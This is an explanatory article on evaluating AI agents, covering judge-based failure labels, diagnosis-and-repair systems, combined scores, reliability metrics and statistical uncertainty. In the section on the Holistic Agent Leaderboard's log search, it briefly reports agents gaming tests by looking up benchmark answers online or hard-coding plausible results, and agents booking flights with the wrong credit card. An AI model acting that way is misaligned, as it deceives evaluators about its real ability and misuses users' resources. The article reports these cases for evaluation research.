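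Three judges may agree on the wrong step because they share a weakness. If their mistakes were independent, they would rarely all choose the same wrong step out of 20. But all three read the whole log at once, the approach that found the exact step least often on Who&When in Deng and colleagues' comparison. If each rates the division at step 14 of the bridge run as more likely to be the mistake than the search at step 3, all three will choose the wrong step. Confident closing messages can also mislead several judges in the same way.

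More votes therefore don't guarantee better labels. On TRAIL, a set of 148 longer runs, Raj and colleagues found that one reading by Opus scored 0.482 and cost $1.59 per run. A majority vote over four readings scored 0.430 and cost $6.52, while a panel of four different models scored 0.431. Searching again with a single judge scored highest, at 0.543, and cost $3.43.

The ReCast labels are still useful, since the model trained on them found the human-labelled step on Who&When far more often than a random choice would. But this tests the labels only indirectly, and people reviewed only the runs on which the judges had no majority. A blind human check of some of the 766 unanimous cases would show how often the judges agreed on a wrong label.

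### How wrong labels change the shares

Suppose 60 of 100 failures are really retrieval errors and 40 are reasoning errors. A judge mislabels 25% of the retrieval errors as reasoning errors and 10% of the reasoning errors as retrieval errors.

| True cause | Labelled retrieval | Labelled reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval (60) | 45 | 15 |
| Reasoning (40) | 4 | 36 |
| Reported total | 49 | 51 |

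The judge labels 81% of cases correctly, but its totals rank the two causes in the wrong order. A team that trusted those totals would start by working on reasoning. If the judge had instead mislabelled 15 cases in each direction, it would have been right only 70% of the time, but its totals would have been correct because the errors would have cancelled out.

Human labels on a random sample can correct the totals. If s is the share of true retrieval errors that the judge labels correctly, and f is the share of other errors that it wrongly calls retrieval, then

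true share = (reported share − f) / (s − f) = (0.49 − 0.10) / (0.75 − 0.10) = 0.60

The correction becomes unstable when s and f are close, and a small sample gives poor estimates of both. The correction also can't show which individual labels are wrong.

Real judges also make more mistakes on some causes of failure than on others. In *Doctor-RAG*, Jiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to diagnose failed searches by imitating the labels of a larger one, Qwen3.5-Plus. The two models' labels matched in 81.3% of cases overall, but in only 62.0% of cases where the agent had searched for the wrong thing. They matched in 89.1% of cases where a good search had returned the wrong pages. A chart based on the small model's labels could therefore attribute too many failures to the search engine and too few to the agent's queries. Agreement between the two models also doesn't prove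 that either is right.

### Does diagnosis pay?

Doctor-RAG uses its diagnosis to repair the run. It names one of four faults and the point where the fault began, keeps the steps before that point, and applies a matching repair:

| Diagnosis | Repair |
|---|---|
| Right answer in the wrong format | Rewrite the answer |
| Wrong reasoning from sufficient evidence | Reason again from the point of failure |
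| Good search, wrong pages | Reword the search and retrieve more pages |
| Misdirected search | Make a new plan and continue from there |

Jiao and colleagues tested Doctor-RAG on failed runs from three sets of questions that require several facts. For ReAct, a common agent design, running on Qwen3-8B, Doctor-RAG repaired 21.8% of the failures. Running the agent again fixed 12.2%, and RAG-Critic, an earlier system that diagnoses the failure and makes a new plan, fixed 13.9%. A second attempt sometimes succeeds by luck, so the fair measure of Doctor-RAG's benefit is its 9.6-point gain over rerunning. Doctor-RAG was also faster because it reused the sound part of each run. On one question set, all the repairs took 308 seconds, compared with 713 for the reruns.

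Accurate diagnosis appears to help with repair. Across all the tests, Doctor-RAG repaired 22.1% of failures when its diagnosis matched the larger model's label and 10.5% when it didn't. This may be partly because some failures are easier both to diagnose and to repair, but the gap also appears within each of the four failure types. Removing parts of the diagnosis gives stronger evidence. On the hardest question set, the average gain in accuracy fell from 11.4 points to 8.6 when the system ignored where the fault began, and to 6.3 when it ignored the type of fault.

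Doctor-RAG was most successful with format errors, repairing 39.5% of them, but the agent had already found the right answer in those cases, so some of the benefit is less impressive than it looks. The system also works only on runs already known to have failed, which a company without reference answers would first have to find. Jiao and colleagues did not test what the repairs would do to correct answers.

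FAMA uses diagnosis to change the agent before its next attempt. Saeidi, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *FAMA*, first run a basic agent and have language models identify the main causes of its failures. Another model then chooses helpers to address them, such as one that extracts the relevant rules or one that keeps track of what the customer has said. They compared the result on τ-bench with two basic agents and with IRMA, an earlier system that always uses the same helpers. The success rates below are averages over four Qwen models:

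| Tasks | ReAct | Function calling | IRMA | FAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 26.3% | 18.6% | 29.3% | 32.6% |
| Retail | 31.0% | 28.0% | 30.8% | 39.3% |

(The paper reports smaller average gains over ReAct, 4.6 points on airline and 5.3 on retail, apparently because it also averages in pass^2 to pass^5.)

The helpers ran on Qwen2.5-72B even when the agent was a much smaller model, so part of the gain probably came from the larger model. When the agent also ran on Qwen2.5-72B, FAMA beat ReAct by 4.8 points on airline tasks and only 0.7 on retail tasks. Its advantage in consistency was larger, with pass^5 rising from 10.0% to 18.0% on airline and from 20.9% to 27.0% on retail. ReAct had the higher success rate on airline when the agent ran on Qwen3-32B.

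FAMA also appears to have been tested on the tasks whose failures it had diagnosed, so the gains may not carry over to new tasks. None of its four failure categories covers a faulty test, although Kirgis and colleagues found flaws in half of the airline tasks.

Deng and colleagues provide better evidence that a diagnosis can help with new tasks. They used DeFA to analyse the failures in Trace2Skill, a system that turns lessons from past runs into written instructions for an agent. The system learned from 100 spreadsheet tasks, and they tested the instructions on 100 others. Accuracy was 6 to 15 points higher than with Trace2Skill's own failure analysis in all four combinations of model and starting instructions. With only 100 test tasks, a 6-point gain in one combination could be luck, but luck is a less likely explanation for gains in all four.

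## Should the separate measures be combined into one score?

An evaluator who has measured an agent's answers, citations and spending can report each result separately or merge them into one score. The method of merging can decide which agent comes out ahead. Suppose two research agents, C and D, each attempt 100 different tasks like the bridge question:

| Share of runs | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
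| Right answer | 80% | 70% |
| Every claim cited and supported | 60% | 85% |
| Within budget | 90% | 80% |
| All three at once | 55% | 48% |

The usual ways of reporting these results favour different agents and suit different decisions:

| Method | Winner | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Table of separate measures | None | What to repair in each agent |
| Average with equal weights | D, by 78.3 to 76.7 | Which agent to buy, if equal weights match the buyer's priorities |
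| Average with 60% of the weight on right answers and 20% on each of the others | C, by 78 to 75 | Which agent to buy, if right answers matter most |
| Gating | C, by 55 to 48 | Which agent to use when any one fault makes a run useless |
| Set of agents that no other beats on every measure | Both stay in | Which agents to shortlist for users with different priorities |

C has the highest weighted average whenever right answers carry more than 43% of the weight and the other two measures split the rest equally. An average also lets a strength make up for an unrelated weakness. Under equal weights, a run with a wrong answer, faultless citations and a low cost earns two thirds of the points, even though its answer is useless.

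Converting measures in other units into points introduces hidden weights. If C costs $1.00 per run and D costs $0.60, D leads by 20 points on a scale where $0 scores 100 and $2 scores zero, but by only 4 points if $10 scores zero.

Gating needs no weights, but its result depends on which faults occur together. C's faults tend to fall in the same runs, so 55 runs have none. If the faults had been independent, only about 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 43% of C's runs would have passed, and D would have won. Readers can't work out the gated score from the first three rows of the table. A gate also treats a trivial fault like a serious one, as it did with the corrupt successes on τ-bench.

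The Pareto frontier is the set of agents that no other agent beats, where beating an agent means being at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. A third agent with scores of 65%, 80% and 75% would not be on the frontier, because D is better on all three. Adding measures usually makes the frontier larger, since an agent that is weak on the existing measures may be the best on a new one.

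### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Researchers at Princeton University built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard to compare agents on both accuracy and cost. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs by nine models on nine benchmarks, covering coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000.

For each benchmark, they plotted accuracy against cost and drew the frontier. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on it, and the most expensive run was on it for only one benchmark. On a set of scientific data tasks, for example, GPT-5 scored 30% and o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. A table of success rates would put GPT-5 first, whereas with the frontier the buyer can decide whether three more points are worth the money.

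The frontier also depends on whether agents' resource use is measured in tokens or dollars. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for three of eight benchmarks when Kapoor and colleagues counted tokens, but for only one when they counted dollars. A frontier in dollars can also go out of date even if the agents don't change, because prices can change quickly. The price of OpenAI's o3, for example, had fallen by 80% since its release.

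Neither accuracy nor cost shows how an agent reached its result, so the researchers also had a language model search the logs of some benchmarks for particular kinds of behaviour. It found that:

- In eight cases, an agent found the benchmark's answer online instead of solving the task.
- Some agents hard-coded plausible results to get past a test.
- Some booked flights with the wrong credit card.
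- On two benchmarks, the final answer broke an explicit instruction in over 60% of failed tasks.
- In roughly 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks, the agent met an obstacle in its surroundings, such as a crashing browser or a missing file.

*A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs* (Kirgis, 2025) gives an example of the first kind. Claude 3.7 Sonnet saw the benchmark's dataset in its search results, opened the page and read the answer.

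The log search also exposed that one harness for τ-bench, from the benchmark's official repository, included real benchmark tasks among its worked examples. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this after paying for the runs, and they excluded the results. Combining the scores differently would not have revealed the leak.

These counts are less certain than the scores, because the researchers checked only a sample of the logs that the language model had flagged.

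### Twelve measures of reliability

The same research group later built a combined score for reliability, meaning how dependably an agent behaves rather than how often it succeeds. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, presented it at ICML. They took four dimensions from the engineering of aircraft, nuclear plants and other safety-critical systems, and defined twelve metrics, each running from 0 to 1:

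| Dimension | Metric | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Repeated runs of a task all pass or all fail |
| Consistency | Types of action | Repeated runs use the same actions in similar proportions |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Repeated runs take the actions in a similar order |
| Consistency | Resources | Repeated runs use similar amounts of money, time and calls |
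| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy holds up when tools fail |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy holds up when data formats or tool names change |
| Robustness | Prompt | Accuracy holds up when the request is reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration | The agent's stated confidence matches its success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | The agent is more confident in runs that pass, measured by AUROC |
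| Predictability | Brier score | Confidence is close to 1 in passing runs and close to 0 in failing ones |
| Safety | Compliance | Few tasks involve a broken rule |
| Safety | Harm | The violations that do occur are mild |

Outcome consistency is

C_out = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of a task's runs that pass. Suppose one agent always passes one task and always fails another. Both tasks score 1, so its consistency is 1. A second agent passes each of the two tasks half the time, so both score (2 × 0.5 − 1)² = 0. Both agents succeed in 50% of runs, but a user of the first can learn which task to keep away from it.

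Resource consistency uses the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean:

C_res = exp(−average of σ/μ over the resources)

If a task costs $0.40 on average with a standard deviation of $0.10, the ratio of standard deviation to mean is 0.25 for money. If it takes 60 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 30, the ratio for time is 0.5. The average of the two ratios is 0.375, and the score is exp(−0.375) = 0.69. If every run used the same amount of money and time, the score would be 1.

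Rabanser and colleagues combine the metrics in two stages:

consistency = (outcome + trajectory + resources) / 3

robustness = (faults + environment + prompt) / 3

predictability = Brier score

overall reliability = (consistency + robustness + predictability) / 3

The trajectory term is the average of the two metrics for actions. The total does not include calibration and discrimination separately because the Brier score reflects both.

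Safety has its own score, which stays out of the total:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

An average hides rare disasters. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1% would still have a safety score of 0.99. The researchers therefore treat safety as a hard constraint.

Including safety in an averaged score can raise the score of an agent that breaks rules. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* page, GPT-5.5 scored 0.839 for consistency, 0.973 for robustness and 0.844 for predictability, for an overall score of 0.885. It also broke a rule in 6.4% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.6 out of 1, which gives a safety score of 0.962. Including safety as a fourth equal part would raise the overall score to 0.905.

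### What the reliability scores showed

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require browsing the web and working with files, and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks left after faulty ones were removed. Each model ran every task five times, and the researchers also repeated the tasks with reworded requests, altered data formats and deliberate tool faults.

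Accuracy rose steadily over those two years, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The dimensions of reliability also improved unevenly. Newer models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules, but outcome consistency stayed low. Agents tended to choose the same types of action on every run, but in a different order. Most handled tool faults well, but some still did worse when the request was reworded.

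On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 79.5% and a reliability of 0.89. The earlier GPT-5.2 had 60.3% and 0.81, according to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's page *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Predictability accounts for more than 60% of the gain in reliability. A customer who needs the same outcome every time would care more about outcome consistency, which rose only from 0.795 to 0.829.

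The GAIA results show why reliability alone is a poor basis for choosing an agent. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, an agent with 25.7% accuracy has a reliability of 0.82, while GPT-5.5, with 62.8% accuracy, has 0.79. The weaker agent ranks higher mainly because its consistency is 0.80, compared with 0.61 for GPT-5.5, and much of that consistency comes from failing the same questions every time. The agent with the lowest accuracy, 12.9%, has the same outcome consistency as the agent with the highest reliability (0.84). Rabanser and colleagues designed the reliability metrics to be separate from accuracy and intend readers to look at both.

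A frontier does not solve this problem. On GAIA, five of the 15 agents are on the frontier for accuracy, consistency, predictability and robustness. One of them answers only 34.4% of the questions correctly. It is on the frontier because its robustness is 1.00, which means only that its low accuracy did not fall further when conditions changed.

### Problems inside the score

The combined score may understate the differences between agents. On GAIA it runs only from 0.69 to 0.85, partly because 14 of the 15 agents have a robustness of at least 0.86, so a third of the score barely separates them. The test for faults was also mild. The published pseudocode injects a fault into 20% of calls, but the harness then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. The share of calls that return an error to the agent is therefore only

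0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1%

Near-perfect scores for handling faults may say as much about the retries as about the agents.

Outcome consistency has a different problem, caused by the small number of runs. An agent that passes a task exactly half the time should score 0, but with five runs its average score would be 0.2. It cannot pass exactly half of five runs, and chance will often produce four or five matching results.

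Predictability also depends partly on accuracy. An agent that always reports 100% confidence has a Brier score, in the form used here, equal to its success rate. If it solves more tasks but still reports 100% confidence on every task, its reliability score goes up.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They tested only one harness per benchmark, relied on an LLM to judge safety, and set the models' randomness to zero where they could, which may make agents look more consistent than they are in normal use. They also warn that developers could optimise for the scores without fixing the underlying faults.

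### How certain is a failure rate?

Every score above is an estimate from a limited number of runs, and rates of particular faults are especially uncertain because each fault is fairly rare. If 5 of 100 independent runs contain an unsupported claim, the observed rate p is 5%. A standard 95% interval for the true rate, the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where n is the number of runs and z is 1.96. The result is about 2% to 11%. An agent with 10 such runs in 100 has an interval of about 6% to 17%, so the two overlap, although one figure is double the other. An evaluator who wanted an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 5% and 10% would need about 430 runs of each agent.

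Even if 100 runs contain no catastrophic action, the true rate could be as high as about 3%.

A count is useful only with a suitable denominator. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, point out that reports of AI incidents rarely record exposure, such as the hours worked or the number of tool calls, so readers cannot calculate a rate from them. Khan's collection of budget overruns also lacks this information. The right denominator depends on the fault. Failures per run would make an agent with long runs look worse than one with short runs, even if both made the same number of mistakes per tool call.

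### Repeated runs are not independent

The interval of 2% to 11% assumes 100 separate tasks. Many evaluations instead run 20 tasks five times each. Runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so they form clusters, and each extra run adds less information than a new task would. A common correction is

effective number of runs = total runs / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. If ρ is 0.6, the 100 runs are worth only 100 / 3.4 = 29 independent ones. The interval around 5% then widens to about 1% to 19%.

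Evaluators can avoid estimating ρ by using a bootstrap. They repeatedly draw whole tasks at random, with all their runs, and recalculate the rate each time. The spread of these rates gives the interval. Repeated runs are still needed to measure consistency, but they can't replace a wider range of tasks.

Publishing more measures creates more chances to mistake random variation for a real difference. Fifteen agents form 105 pairs, and comparing every pair on twelve metrics takes 1,260 tests. Even if all the agents were identical, we would expect about 63 of those tests to pass the usual 5% threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction makes the threshold stricter to limit the expected share of false findings among the differences reported. Combining the measures into a single score before testing has the advantage of reducing the number of tests to 105.

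### Most steps on the frontier are unresolved

In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) tested whether agents on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's cost-accuracy frontiers really differ in accuracy. For seven benchmarks, they recalculated each run's cost from its token records and compared each agent on the frontier with the next more expensive one, which had higher measured accuracy. In 27 of 35 comparisons, the data were not enough to show that the more expensive agent was really more accurate.

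| Benchmark | Tasks | Unresolved steps | Smallest gap that could pass the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 48 | 3 of 4 | 12.5 points |
| USACO | 307 | 0 of 4 | 2.0 points |
| SciCode | 65 | 2 of 2 | 9.2 points |
| CORE-Bench | 45 | 7 of 8 | 13.3 points |
| GAIA | 165 | 7 of 9 | 3.6 points |
| τ-bench airline | 50 | 6 of 6 | 12.0 points |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 2 of 2 | 18.2 points |

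The last column follows from the test they used, the exact McNemar test, which looks only at the tasks that one agent passed and the other failed. If there are m such tasks and all of them favour the same agent, the probability of a result this lopsided by chance is

2 × (1/2)^m

For five tasks this is 6.3% and for six it is 3.1%, so it takes at least six tasks to get below 5%. So the smallest gap that can pass on a benchmark with n tasks is 6/n. Any task that favours the other agent raises the requirement. In the invented example, C's lead of 55 to 48 under gating would pass only if D beat C on no more than one of the 100 tasks.

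On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 software repairs of which the analysis used 48, the most accurate run cost $170.78. Another run cost $34.16 and scored 14.6 points lower, a gap of seven tasks that was not statistically significant. A buyer could reasonably try the cheaper agent on more tasks but shouldn't assume that it is just as good, because the researchers could confirm that the difference was within ten points either way for only 4.8% of the pairs on this benchmark.

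The count of 27 out of 35 understates how informative the leaderboard is, because neighbours on a frontier often have similar accuracy. Among all pairs of runs on SWE-bench Verified Mini, 40.1% were unresolved. Correcting for multiple comparisons accounts for little of this, since 36.9% were unresolved without the correction. The main problem is the small number of tasks. USACO, which has 307 tasks, had no unresolved steps.

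Errors in cost can distort a frontier too. For one run, the leaderboard published a cost of $489.29, but Srinivasan and Menzies calculated $41.76 from the token records, probably because the original figure counted cached tokens twice.

### When more tasks do not help

How many tasks are enough depends on what the ranking is supposed to compare. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 benchmarks and separated lasting differences between models from differences that depend on the task or the harness. For one benchmark, the reliability of a ranking of models is

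reliability = M / (M + T/t + H/h + E/(t × h))

Here M is the variance due to lasting differences between models, T is the variance that arises because some models suit some tasks better, H is the corresponding variance for harnesses, and E is everything left over. The benchmark has t tasks and h harnesses. Adding tasks shrinks T/t and the last term, but not H/h. If H is as large as M and the test uses two harnesses, reliability cannot exceed 1 / (1 + 1/2) = 0.67, however many tasks it has.

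Rankings of complete systems, each a model in a fixed harness, had reliabilities of 0.935 to 0.994, while rankings of the models alone had reliabilities of 0.148 to 0.841. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of a model ranking by less than 0.1. A company that will use a model in the tested harness can therefore trust these leaderboards more than a company that will use its own harness.

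The high figures for complete systems are consistent with the unresolved frontier steps because the two measure different things. When some systems solve 20% of tasks and others 80%, the overall order can be very stable even if a test can't distinguish the second-ranked system from the third.

Hardy and colleagues also found that averaging can help when ranking models across many kinds of work. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. This average combines one measure, success, across different tasks, so the peculiarities of each benchmark partly cancel out. The same reasoning doesn't justify averaging success with citation quality and cost, because those are different qualities.

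### One number or several?

Anyone who chooses an agent has to rank the candidates, and a single score makes the trade-offs explicit. Without one, a manager given a table of twelve measures will still weigh them, but probably in a way that nobody else can check. The ranking doesn't have to be exact, though. Srinivasan and Menzies simulated a simple method that gives every candidate an equal budget, drops the worse half and repeats. Their target was to choose, 80% of the time, an affordable agent that was not clearly worse than the best affordable one. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, the method met this target for 6.6% of the cost of testing every agent on every task. The simulation assumed that evaluators knew the cost of each run in advance, which they normally don't.

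A single score is more necessary for training an agent than for choosing one, because common reinforcement learning methods give each run one reward. A gated reward, which a run earns only by meeting every requirement, prevents an agent from making up for an invented citation by spending less. But it can leave too little to learn from. If adding requirements lowers an agent's chance of passing from 50% to 10%, the chance that all four runs in a group fail rises from 6% to 66%, and GRPO can't learn from such a group because it compares rewards within the group. A weighted sum gives partial credit and so preserves differences between runs, but the model may learn to meet the easy requirements and neglect the hard ones.

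Comparison over time is a weaker argument for a single score than it appears, because a score that is easy to plot still means little if the test changes. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard declared CORE-Bench solved after a change of harness and corrections to the grading had more than doubled Claude Opus 4.5's score. A chart of those scores would have suggested a jump in ability, although the model was the same. Separate measures have this problem too, but they make it easier to see which part of the result changed.

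A fixed score also leaves developers less room to advertise only the measure on which their agent does best. This works only if someone else sets the weights before the results are known. Otherwise, C's developer could defend putting 60% of the weight on right answers, and D's could defend equal weights. Rabanser and colleagues invite users to reweight or drop measures to suit their own work, since a brainstorming tool, for example, should not give the same ideas every time. That is sensible for users, but a developer with the same freedom could choose the weights that make its agent look best.

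The case for separate scores is strongest when good results elsewhere can't make up for a fault. For example, a lower cost doesn't make up for a payment from the wrong card. For such faults, a minimum standard is better than a weight in a combined score. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings* page recommends setting minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent goes into production. It suggests stricter requirements for agents that act alone than for those whose work a person reviews.

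A practical procedure would therefore apply the minimum standards first, rank the remaining agents by a score with weights fixed in advance, and publish the separate measures beside it. The standards must also allow for uncertainty. Suppose a company accepts an agent only if it can be reasonably sure that fewer than 10% of the agent's runs contain an unsupported claim. It would reject an agent with unsupported claims in 5 of 100 runs, because the upper limit of the confidence interval is 11%, but would accept one with the same observed rate over 200 separate tasks, where the upper limit is 9%.
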